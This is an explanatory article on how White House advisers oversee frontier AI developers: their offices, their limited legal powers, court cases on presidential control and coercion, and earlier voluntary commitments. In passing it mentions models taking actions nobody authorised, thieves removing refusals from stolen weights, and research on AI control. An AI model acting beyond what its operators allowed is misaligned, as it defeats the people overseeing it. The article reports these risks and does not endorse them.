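# White House advisers and the oversight of frontier AI developers: role, authority and limits

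## Who advises the president on AI, and what is there to monitor?

A small group of officials and outside experts advises the president of the United States on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them work in the Executive Office of the President, the offices people usually mean by "the White House". The group includes the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director, the chief of staff and a coordinator whom the press calls the "AI czar". A council of outside members, several of whom head technology companies, also advises the president.

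Much of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* noted in October 2026 that Congress has not passed a law that broadly regulates how such companies develop or use AI. California and some other states have their own rules. Frontier developers need no approval for a new model comparable to the federal approval that drug makers need before selling a new medicine, so more of the federal response falls to advisers than in most industries.

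In the names of recent White House bodies, "super intelligence" means AI, because President Trump prefers the phrase to "artificial intelligence". Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The legal definition of AI is very broad. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an online copy of the relevant federal law, defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A program that recommends films would qualify, but the advisers are worried about a much smaller set of models.

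### From training to release

A frontier developer first trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's "weights", until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains it further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers or finished tasks, so that it follows instructions, writes software and refuses certain requests.

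Staff test the model during development, and many companies let their own engineers use it and give selected partners early access. After release, customers usually reach the model through the company's servers, where the company can still restrict or withdraw it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. These stages overlap. A model may do useful work or cause trouble inside a company well before its launch, so an official who first hears of it on launch day has missed that earlier use.

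A government might first want to know what dangerous things a model can do. These abilities emerge from training, and the developer discovers them by testing. The Commerce Department has its own small testing centre, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing, the commerce secretary told the centre to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added radiological, nuclear and explosive threats to the list.

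The model's security also matters. Weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying for its training and can try to remove its refusals. A government would therefore want to know who has access to the files and how well the company could withstand a foreign intelligence service. It would also want to know whether the model stays within the limits its operators set. The Action Plan recommended research on that problem, under the name AI control.

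There are also incidents to monitor, such as a theft, a customer using the model for a crime, or a model taking actions nobody authorised. The company normally learns of these first. The Action Plan recommended strengthening the federal government's ability to respond to AI incidents, but it can respond only to those that someone reports.

Release plans are the last item to monitor, and information about them loses its value soonest. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, banks, airlines and agencies need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool, so advance notice of a release is more useful to the government than an explanation afterwards. The repairs can also cause disruption. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, attributed a string of outages at banks,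 airlines and federal agencies to patches for flaws that AI had identified. Administration officials attributed the outages to unrelated technical problems and system upgrades.

Outsiders can test a released model, but they can learn much less about an unreleased one, or about a company's security and internal incidents, unless the company or someone inside it tells them.

### What "oversight" can mean

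A statute is a law that Congress has passed. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials under him, based on powers that the Constitution or a statute gives him. An agency is a government body, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission, that carries out statutes and may have powers over private companies.

In Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, Trump gave his science adviser, his "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" and his national security adviser 180 days to write an AI action plan. He also told them to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind any action found to obstruct the new policy, as far as the law allowed. All of the order's instructions are to federal officials, not companies. Such instructions can be short-lived.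 Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, when it was less than fifteen months old.

People use the word "oversight" for at least four activities: watching a company, advising the president, coordinating agencies, and commanding a company. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into bank networks. An official who obtains the test results is watching. When she tells the president how serious they are and what he might do, she is advising. If she gets the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department to agree on one plan, she is coordinating. Commanding would mean requiring the company to delay the release, with a legal penalty if it refused.

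White House advisers mostly do the first three. For the fourth, they generally need an agency with the legal power to act. News reports and official papers often blur the difference. The House Science Committee's paper, for instance, uses "oversee" to describe the White House science office's role in the Action Plan, where the word refers to the work of federal agencies, not to inspecting companies.

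### The offices and who holds them

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Post or body | Legal origin | Senate vote on its head? | Holder | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director, Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Statute of 1976 | Yes | Michael Kratsios | Advice on science and technology |
| National Cyber Director | Statute of 2021 | Yes | Jay Clayton (acting); Kirsten Davies awaits a Senate vote | Advice on cybersecurity and coordination of agencies |
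| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | Executive order | No | David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, co-chairs | Outside advice and reports |
| White House chief of staff | Presidential appointment | No | Stephen Miller | Management of the president's staff and agenda |
| AI czar | Presidential announcement | No | Jay Clayton | Coordination of AI policy |

OSTP is the oldest of the specialist offices. Under the 1976 statute (govinfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*), the director's "primary function" is to advise on the scientific and technological aspects of issues that reach the highest levels of government. The director also helps the budget office review research spending and helps the president coordinate federal research. The president may appoint up to four associate directors with the Senate's consent. OSTP is small and borrows many of its staff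 from other agencies.

One clause in the statute comes close to a duty to monitor. It requires the director to "gather timely and authoritative information" about significant developments and trends in science and technology. What frontier developers do surely counts as a significant development, but the clause covers whole fields and does not mention the files of particular firms. Congress went a little further in 1992, when it let the director set up a board to "monitor and, as appropriate, foster" the American industry for high-resolution imaging equipment. Kratsios has a similar pair of tasks today, since his office coordinated an Action Plan that aims to speed up American AI and to have the government test its dangers.

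The Senate confirmed Kratsios in March 2025, and Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) still listed him as director in late November 2026. Like most of his predecessors, he is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), the title that executive orders tend to use. Congress created the directorship, and Kratsios appeared before a House subcommittee in that role in January 2026. The APST is a member of the president's personal staff, whom the president can appoint without Senate confirmation.

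Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. The statute (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*) makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals, reports to Congress every year and prepares the federal response to major cyberattacks. The director is also to monitor how well federal departments carry out cyber strategy, but to "coordinate and consult" with companies. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, argued that because the post lacks independent legal authority, the president has wide latitude to decide how much influence the director has.

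The office has modest resources. It had more than 70 staff when the Senate confirmed an earlier director, Harry Coker, in 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *Senate Confirms New White House Cyber Director*. The director may hire up to 75 people outside normal federal employment and pay rules, and may borrow others from agencies for up to three years. The administration asked for about $17 million for fiscal year 2027, a cut of around $3 million or 18 percent, if an analysis on longform.social is correct. Its rounded figures don't quite match (an 18 percent cut to $17 million would be nearer $3.7 million), so they indicate only the rough scale. That money has to cover all of national cyber policy, of which AI is one part.

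The post has also just changed hands. Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee official, held it until November 2026. He helped lead the response that spring when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks, and he implemented the June executive order meant to give the government more visibility into models before release. The Journal also reported that he clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome regulation. Senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him, and a person familiar with the change told the paper that Trump removed him for the same reason. The director serves "at the pleasure of the President", so Trump needed no further grounds to remove him.

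The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director, then decided to nominate her for the permanent post. A White House official told MeriTalk that a nominee awaiting a Senate vote cannot also fill the job temporarily (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Trump sent her nomination to the Senate on 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *President Trump Sends 10 New Nominations to Senate Amid Cyber Shakeup*. In the meantime, Jay Clayton runs the office and Davies works there as a senior adviser.

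PCAST is an advisory body. Trump established it through Executive Order 14177 and appointed its first members in March 2026; the Energy Department gives it administrative and technical support. CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel* listed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen among the members in November. Their inside knowledge of the industry is the reason to consult them. But Zuckerberg runs a frontier developer, and Huang and Su have headed companies that sell AI chips, so the council is poorly placed to monitor the industry independently.

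The chief of staff needs no technical knowledge of AI to affect how the government handles it. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump names Stephen Miller chief of staff, replacing Susie Wiles* (2026) described the job as driving the president's agenda, managing his staff and pressing allies and opponents to go along. Miller took over on 9 November and within two weeks had helped to change who supervised the government's early access to AI models, though he had no formal duty in cybersecurity. Replacing Cairncross was among his first tasks, according to the Journal's source, and other American outlets reported that Miller had pushed for the removal himself and begun the search that led to Davies.

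"AI czar" is a nickname for a job that Congress has never defined. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was the first to hold it under Trump. His formal title was Special Advisor, a post named in Executive Order 14179, which shows that a president can assign real work to a post that no statute mentions. Sacks left in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). On 4 October Trump gave the role to Clayton and put him in charge of a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The Senate confirmed him earlier in the year as Director of National Intelligence, the head of the country's intelligence agencies. The AI czar role does not require Senate confirmation, and the Senate has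 not voted on him for it.

Clayton is therefore intelligence director, AI czar and acting National Cyber Director at once, as Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*. One person holding all three jobs can pass a warning along quickly, and a White House official pointed out that Clayton had already been working closely with the cyber office, the National Security Council and the National Security Agency. The drawback is that Congress designed the cyber post as a separate source of advice. The statute requires the National Cyber Director to coordinate with the Director of National Intelligence on several matters, but Clayton will hold both posts until the Senate confirms Davies.

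## What legal power does a White House adviser have over an AI company?

Clayton's posts give him a good deal of influence over AI companies, but neither of his White House jobs gives him the power to issue orders to them. The same is true of the other advisers. A federal official can command a private firm only if a statute or, much more rarely, a clause of the Constitution gives him that power. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that Congress creates the offices of the executive branch and gives them power by delegating authority. An adviser's legal power therefore depends on the powers in the statute that established the post, if there is one, and on what the president can lawfully add.

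### What the statutes let advisers do

The U.S. Code chapter *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) has the OSTP director give advice, work on the budget, coordinate, gather information, evaluate the federal research effort, start studies, assess new fields, recommend policies and report. The chapter contains no power to subpoena a company (to demand documents or testimony under threat of a court's penalty), inspect its premises, give it orders or fine it.

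A few clauses concern information that companies hold. The director may hold hearings around the country, but only to learn what industry, universities and the public think about national needs and trends in science. A company that stayed away would not break the law. The director may also use the facilities and information of private organisations "with their consent". A frontier developer can therefore refuse to give OSTP its test results, and the director has no legal power to compel it.

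The OSTP director has a better chance of getting information from other parts of the government. Under the U.S. Code, every federal agency "is authorized to furnish" the information that the director considers necessary for his work. An agency may still decline, and trade secret laws can restrict what it shares. But if the Commerce Department already holds a developer's test results, OSTP can ask the department for them without going to the company.

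The director also performs "such other functions and activities as the President may assign". Under that clause, Trump could tell Kratsios to keep a file on every new frontier model, but he could not let Kratsios demand the information for it from the companies, because a president cannot assign a power he does not have.

The National Cyber Director's statute has a similar limit, since the director's role with companies is to coordinate and consult. There is no statute for the AI czar.

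### What an executive order can do to a private company

The leading case on presidential orders and private business is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman feared a shortage of weapons. He issued an executive order telling his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle strikes and had decided against it.

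Truman addressed his order to an official, as presidents usually do, but it was still invalid because the official had no legal power to take over private property. An order to the Commerce Department to "require" safety tests from AI companies would face the same objection unless a statute let the department require them.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts now cite more often than Black's. It sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about the subject. The examples in the table are invented.

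| What Congress has done | The president's power, in Jackson's scheme | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest: he has his own powers and those Congress gave him | He restricts exports of a model under an export-control statute |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain: he has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" | He orders developers to hand over test results, with no statute behind the order |
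| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb": he wins only if the Constitution gives him the matter exclusively | He issues the same order after Congress has made such disclosure voluntary |

Presidents can bind private people by executive order when a statute lets them. For instance, they regularly use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze foreign assets and forbid Americans to deal with named people. But the statute has to cover the action. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act did not let Trump impose tariffs.

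Trump did not claim a power to license AI models in his testing order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement. If a president tried to require licences by executive order alone, he would probably have to defend the order in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The government's lawyers would stress national security, where presidents have more constitutional power of their own. They would still have to explain why that argument should succeed when Truman's wartime need for steel did not justify seizing the mills.

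### Can the president lend his powers to an adviser?

Congress gives some powers to "the President" by name. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the President require a supplier to fill the government's orders before those of other customers. No president can exercise all these powers in person, so a general statute, section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code, lets him delegate them.

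Under the statute, the president can delegate only to the head of a department or agency in the executive branch, or to an official there whose post requires Senate confirmation. He must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He can revoke it at any time, and he remains responsible for what the recipient does. A companion section preserves any right to delegate that the president already had, which gives his lawyers some room to argue for other arrangements.

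White House advisers normally only advise, but presidents have, in unusual cases, delegated authority to them. In a 1984 order on emergency telecommunications, President Reagan made the OSTP director responsible for directing the president's wartime powers over communications networks if the president invoked them. President Obama replaced the order in 2012.

Of the present officials, Clayton and Kratsios are the obvious candidates for a delegation because the Senate has confirmed each of them to lead a federal body. Clayton would qualify as Director of National Intelligence, not as AI czar. Section 301 does not cover Miller and Sacks because their White House roles need no Senate vote. Even a properly published delegation to Clayton could give him only a power that the president already had from Congress or the Constitution.

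### Who has to be an officer?

The Constitution also limits who may hold government power. Under its Appointments Clause, the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress may instead let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers", who work under another officer's supervision.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court defined an officer as anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Congress had let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members of the new Federal Election Commission. The Court held that people chosen this way could not make binding rules or bring enforcement cases. They could still investigate and collect information of the kind Congress collects for itself.

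In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the test to a more junior official, an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency's staff had appointed the judge, who heard a case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser. The Court decided that the judge was an officer because he held a continuing post set up by law, took testimony, ruled on evidence and could punish misconduct at hearings. The staff therefore had no right to appoint him, and Lucia got a new hearing before someone else.

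A White House adviser does not need a formal appointment as an officer as long as he only advises. If an AI czar whom the Senate had never confirmed signed an order fining a developer, the company could challenge the order on the grounds that no statute allowed the fine and that the czar did not validly hold the power to impose it.

The difficult cases concern advisers who make decisions without signing anything. In early 2025 opponents of Elon Musk's cost-cutting work for Trump argued in court that he was running parts of the government without a lawful appointment. A White House official, Joshua Fisher, replied in a sworn statement that Musk was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions. Judge Theodore Chuang, of the federal trial court in Maryland, looked at what Musk had actually done and found in March 2025 that Musk had probably violated the Appointments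 Clause by deciding to close the headquarters of the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later. The government's defence matters for AI policy because an adviser's appointment is easier to defend the less formal power he has, whatever his real influence.

### May the president dictate an agency's decision?

Advisers mostly get results through agencies, so their power depends partly on how far agencies must obey the president. Suppose a statute authorizes "the Secretary of Commerce" to restrict a product's export, and the president wants to restrict a new AI model but the secretary does not. The legal question is whether the decision belongs to the secretary or whether the president can make it instead.

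Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, sorted the scholars on this question into three camps. Some think the Constitution itself gives the president the power to decide. Others think it does not, but that courts should presume Congress meant him to have that power. The third camp, which includes Strauss, thinks the president only oversees the official unless Congress has directly authorised the president to decide.

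The best-known defence of the presumption came from Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, who was then a Harvard professor and had worked in the Clinton White House. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001) describes how Clinton directed agencies to act and then presented the results as his own. Kagan argued that this was lawful because Congress generally leaves the president free to direct how executive officials use the discretion it gives them. She also thought it was good government, because voters know who the president is and he can get a slow bureaucracy moving.

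Strauss replied in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that when Congress gives a decision to a particular official, its choice of official is part of the law. He argued that the president's constitutional duty to see that the law is faithfully executed therefore includes leaving the decision to that official. He summed up the president's role as "Oversight, and not decision." He accepted that a president has a stronger claim to decide in foreign relations and military affairs, or where agencies have conflicting instructions. This could matter for AI, since export controls and classified cyber testing both involve national security.

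Part of the argument is about whether it matters that Congress sometimes requires an official to act "with the approval of the President" and sometimes names only the official. Scholars on Strauss's side think the difference must mean something, because the extra words would be useless if the president could always decide. *Another Word on the President's Statutory Authority Over Agency Action* (2011) disputed this. Leaving independent agencies aside, it found that the choice of wording did not reveal any particular intention about presidential control, and that reading such an intention into it made poor sense of many statutes. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, was more hostile to Kagan, arguing that treating the issue as one of statutory interpretation had let Kagan bypass the constitutional objections to a president who takes over powers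 that Congress gave to somebody else.

The Constitution lets the president require written opinions from the heads of departments. In *Things Left Unsaid, Questions Not Asked*, Strauss reads this as evidence that the framers expected the president to consult those officials but to command the military. The argument is that if the president could already tell department heads what to decide, there would be little reason to give him a separate right to ask for their opinions.

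The two views differ in practice when the secretary refuses the president. On Strauss's view, the president can argue with the secretary and, if that fails, dismiss him, but must then find a replacement and explain the dismissal to the Senate. On Kagan's view, the president can give the order himself, and the secretary has a legal duty to carry it out.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For ninety years, some agencies had extra protection from this kind of control. In 1935, the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members without giving such a reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

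The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. He reasoned that these are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officers who use them, because they "exercise the President's power, not their own". The majority overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

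The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* was about dismissal. The Court did not hold that a president may make an agency's decision himself, or that a decision is void if an official made it against his wishes. Strauss's position has survived as a matter of law, but the Court's reasoning leaves it much weaker. If the power belongs to the president, it is harder to argue that Congress can choose which official has the last word. And the theory that the decision belongs to an FTC member is of little practical use to her if she expects to be fired for saying no. Roberts quoted Kagan's 2001 article in support of his view, but Kagan joined the dissent.

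Some limits on presidential control remain. On the same day, the Court protected a Federal Reserve governor from dismissal in *Trump v. Cook*. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described that ruling as narrow and about the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) pointed out that the Court had not settled whether a president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appoints. Congress can also still impose procedures, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, or a majority large enough that the president's party could not act alone.

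Commentators disagree about how much the ruling matters. In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) expected a relatively minor increase in executive power. The Cato Institute (2026) welcomed the result because presidents can no longer avoid blame for what these agencies do. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, was more worried. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but questioned whether it could also survive a new rule from the FTC and a case before a third agency. He doubted that Congress could easily take the powers back, since a president would probably veto the attempt.

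For frontier developers, the ruling changed little at the Commerce Department, which tests models and controls exports, because the president could already dismiss the commerce secretary at will. It changed more at the FTC, which can investigate any large AI company for unfair or deceptive practices. Before the ruling, FTC members could ignore a call from a White House adviser without risking their jobs.

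The ruling gave presidents no new power over the companies themselves. Roberts cited *Youngstown* among the cases showing that a president is "not all powerful". Courts still review decisions that agencies make under White House direction. Before the ruling, SCOTUSblog wrote that the Court had backed presidents on who serves in the government but had often rejected what agencies did at a president's request. In Trump's first term, for example, the Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the administration had not followed the legal requirements for such a decision.

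None of these theories gives an adviser directive authority. Kagan's argument was about the president. If an adviser tells the commerce secretary that the president wants something done, the secretary may have a duty to obey, depending on which side of the debate is right. If the president has not decided, the adviser's request is only advice, which the secretary may ignore.

### When a request becomes coercion

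An official with no legal power over a company can still intimidate it. The company's main legal protection is the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Officials may argue, criticise and make requests, but they may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech that the officials could not lawfully suppress directly.

An early case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), involved a body rather like an advisory council. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from "objectionable" books and magazines. It could not ban anything or fine anyone. It sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then called to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the titles. The commission's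 lawyers argued that it only gave advice, but the Supreme Court observed that people do not lightly disregard a public officer's thinly veiled threats, and held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) updated the rule. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether she has power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether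 she mentioned consequences, and no single factor decides the case.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued White House staff and other Biden administration officials, alleging that they had pressed companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The users could not show that a particular official's demand had caused a particular removal, because the companies had their own reasons and policies for removing posts. The three dissenters thought that at least one user had shown enough, and that the White House had coerced Facebook. After *Murthy*, outsiders harmed when a company gives in to official pressure will find it hard to sue. The company itself would not have that problem, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the White House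 rather than sue.

Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* gives a more recent example. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to remarks by a late-night host. The chairman publicly suggested that there would be more work for his agency, which has power over broadcasters, unless they took action, and added that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". His brief remarks involved most of the factors in *Vullo*.

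How well these cases protect an AI developer is less clear, because they all concerned expression (books, gun advocacy, posts and a comedian's jokes). They are a close comparison when an adviser wants a model delayed because its answers embarrass the president. But if he wants it delayed because it can break into banks, the government will argue that it is objecting to what a product does rather than to expression. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

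### One telephone call, three versions

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in ten days. Its tests show that the model can find serious flaws in banking software. A White House adviser calls the chief executive and asks her to wait four weeks. The legal position depends on what else he says and what happens next.

In the mildest version, the adviser explains that banks need the time to repair their systems and tells the chief executive that the decision is hers. This is lawful, because an adviser needs no special power to make a request, and OSTP's statute expressly provides for consultation with industry. The chief executive has no legal duty to agree. If she agrees, the company has made its own choice, and a rival or customer who lost money through the delay would find it very hard to sue the adviser.

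An adviser's request gives a company little legal protection if it complies. If the company has promised a customer the model by a certain date, a call from the White House will usually not excuse a breach of the contract. If several developers agree among themselves to a common delay because an adviser asked them to, they may also face antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from government officials did not make a price-fixing agreement legal.

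Suppose the chief executive hesitates, and the adviser remarks that it would be a pity if the Commerce Department had to take a fresh look at the company's overseas customers. He has no power to open such a review, just as the Rhode Island commission had no power to prosecute a bookseller, but a court would still ask whether a reasonable executive would hear a threat. Here she probably would, because the adviser mentioned a consequence and works for a president who can dismiss the commerce secretary. The company would have a strong First Amendment claim if he also said that the White House disliked the model's political answers, but a much less certain one if he spoke only about bank security. The company might have to wait for the department to act and then challenge that action.

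The developer would also struggle to win damages from the adviser. Vullo was a state official, and a federal statute lets people sue state officials for damages when they violate constitutional rights, but an appeals court still held in 2025 that she was immune. Federal officials are not covered by an equivalent statute, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for retaliation against speech. The developer could ask a court to order the adviser to stop, but an order would help less if the release date had already passed. The developer would also need to prove what he said in a private conversation.

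In the last version, the adviser makes his request without a threat, the chief executive refuses, and two days later the Commerce Department orders the company not to send the model abroad without a licence. The company must obey or go to court. Its duty comes from the order and the statute behind it, not from the adviser's call. A court would ask whether the statute covers AI models, whether the right official made the decision and whether the department followed the required steps, although Congress has limited judicial review of some export decisions.

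The call could still become evidence. Suppose the commerce secretary told a court that he had thought the model safe and signed the order only because the adviser insisted. On Strauss's view, he failed to make the decision Congress had given to him. On Kagan's view, the order could stand if the adviser was relaying the president's instruction, but it would still need a lawful reason, and the department could not invent one afterwards. In the census case, the Court rejected the commerce secretary's stated reason for the citizenship question because the evidence showed it was contrived. A developer that received its order two days after refusing a request would ask for the department's emails from those two days.

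## How did White House advisers deal with AI companies before 2026?

Between 2016 and 2025, White House advisers dealt with AI companies mostly through reports, meetings and requests for promises. The only time a president used a statute to make developers report on their most powerful models was in October 2023, and the next president revoked the order.

### The reports of 2016

President Obama's science advisers took up AI in 2016, his last full year in office. John Holdren directed OSTP, and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then working there, led much of the project. They held public workshops with universities, invited written comments, and in October published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* along with a strategic plan for federally funded AI research. The White House added a report on automation and jobs in December.

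*Preparing for the Future* made 23 recommendations, most of them for federal agencies. It recommended that an interagency committee follow progress in AI and tell senior officials about "milestones", meaning signs of a jump in ability. It also asked industry to keep the government updated on its general progress, including any milestone it might reach soon. The advisers attached no penalty to this request, so a company could ignore it.

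Obama left office three months later, and OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. The research plan outlasted the request to industry. Trump's first administration updated it in 2019, and Biden's updated it again in 2023. The plan was easy to keep because it imposed nothing on companies and every administration has to decide how to spend research money.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

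OSTP published the Blueprint in October 2022, after about a year of consultation. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was the office's acting director for much of that year, led the work. The document has five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative where appropriate. The Blueprint was aimed mainly at software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, rather than at frontier models.

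The Blueprint created no rights, despite its title. According to a notice at the front, it was non-binding and was not a statement of government policy. Companies did not sign it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and the advisers began using the Blueprint, which had no legal force, to make requests of AI companies. When Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives in May 2023, officials asked them to act consistently with the Blueprint and with a voluntary risk-management guide from the Commerce Department (White House, 2023).

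### How the promises of July 2023 came about

Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's director from October 2022, had worked in venture capital and run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In March 2023 she took a laptop into the Oval Office and demonstrated the new AI to Biden, according to *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024).

At the May meeting, she met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his deputy Bruce Reed, the national security adviser and the White House counsel also attended, and Biden dropped by. The officials and executives discussed how open companies should be with policymakers and the public, how to check that a system was safe, and how to protect systems from attack. At the companies' request, the White House held a second meeting on cybersecurity.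 Officials also consulted 20 foreign governments on the wording of a set of promises, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research social harms and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

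Where the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then on the market, so they largely did not apply to existing products. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The seven companies were free to refuse, and their reasons for agreeing probably varied. Altman had already asked Congress for regulation that spring. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that the pledges were much weaker than several bills before Congress and could become an excuse to delay them. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR that established firms like such arrangements because they can shape the rules to suit themselves, while newcomers get no say (Michigan Public's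 *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023).

Zients told NPR that the White House would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but that legislation was also needed. He did not name the levers. Officials could not give Axios a timetable for companies to report on themselves or for anyone else to check them, and Axios found no measure of success in the text of the commitments. A month later, in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), Prabhakar said that market realities limit how far companies can go voluntarily, whatever their intentions.

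The one possible legal route to enforcing the companies' voluntary commitments was section 5 of the FTC Act, under which the FTC can punish companies for deceiving customers, as a company may do when it breaks a public promise. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raised this possibility at once. But the FTC would have needed a promise specific enough to break, and companies had committed only "generally" to, for example, protecting children and advancing privacy.

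### The later signatories

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hosted the announcement. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk had launched in the same month as the first commitments, never signed, so the commitments did not cover one of today's main frontier developers.

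The companies that signed in September agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, while the July text covered only models beyond the whole industry's frontier. A company that stayed behind the leaders might never have had a model covered by the July text.

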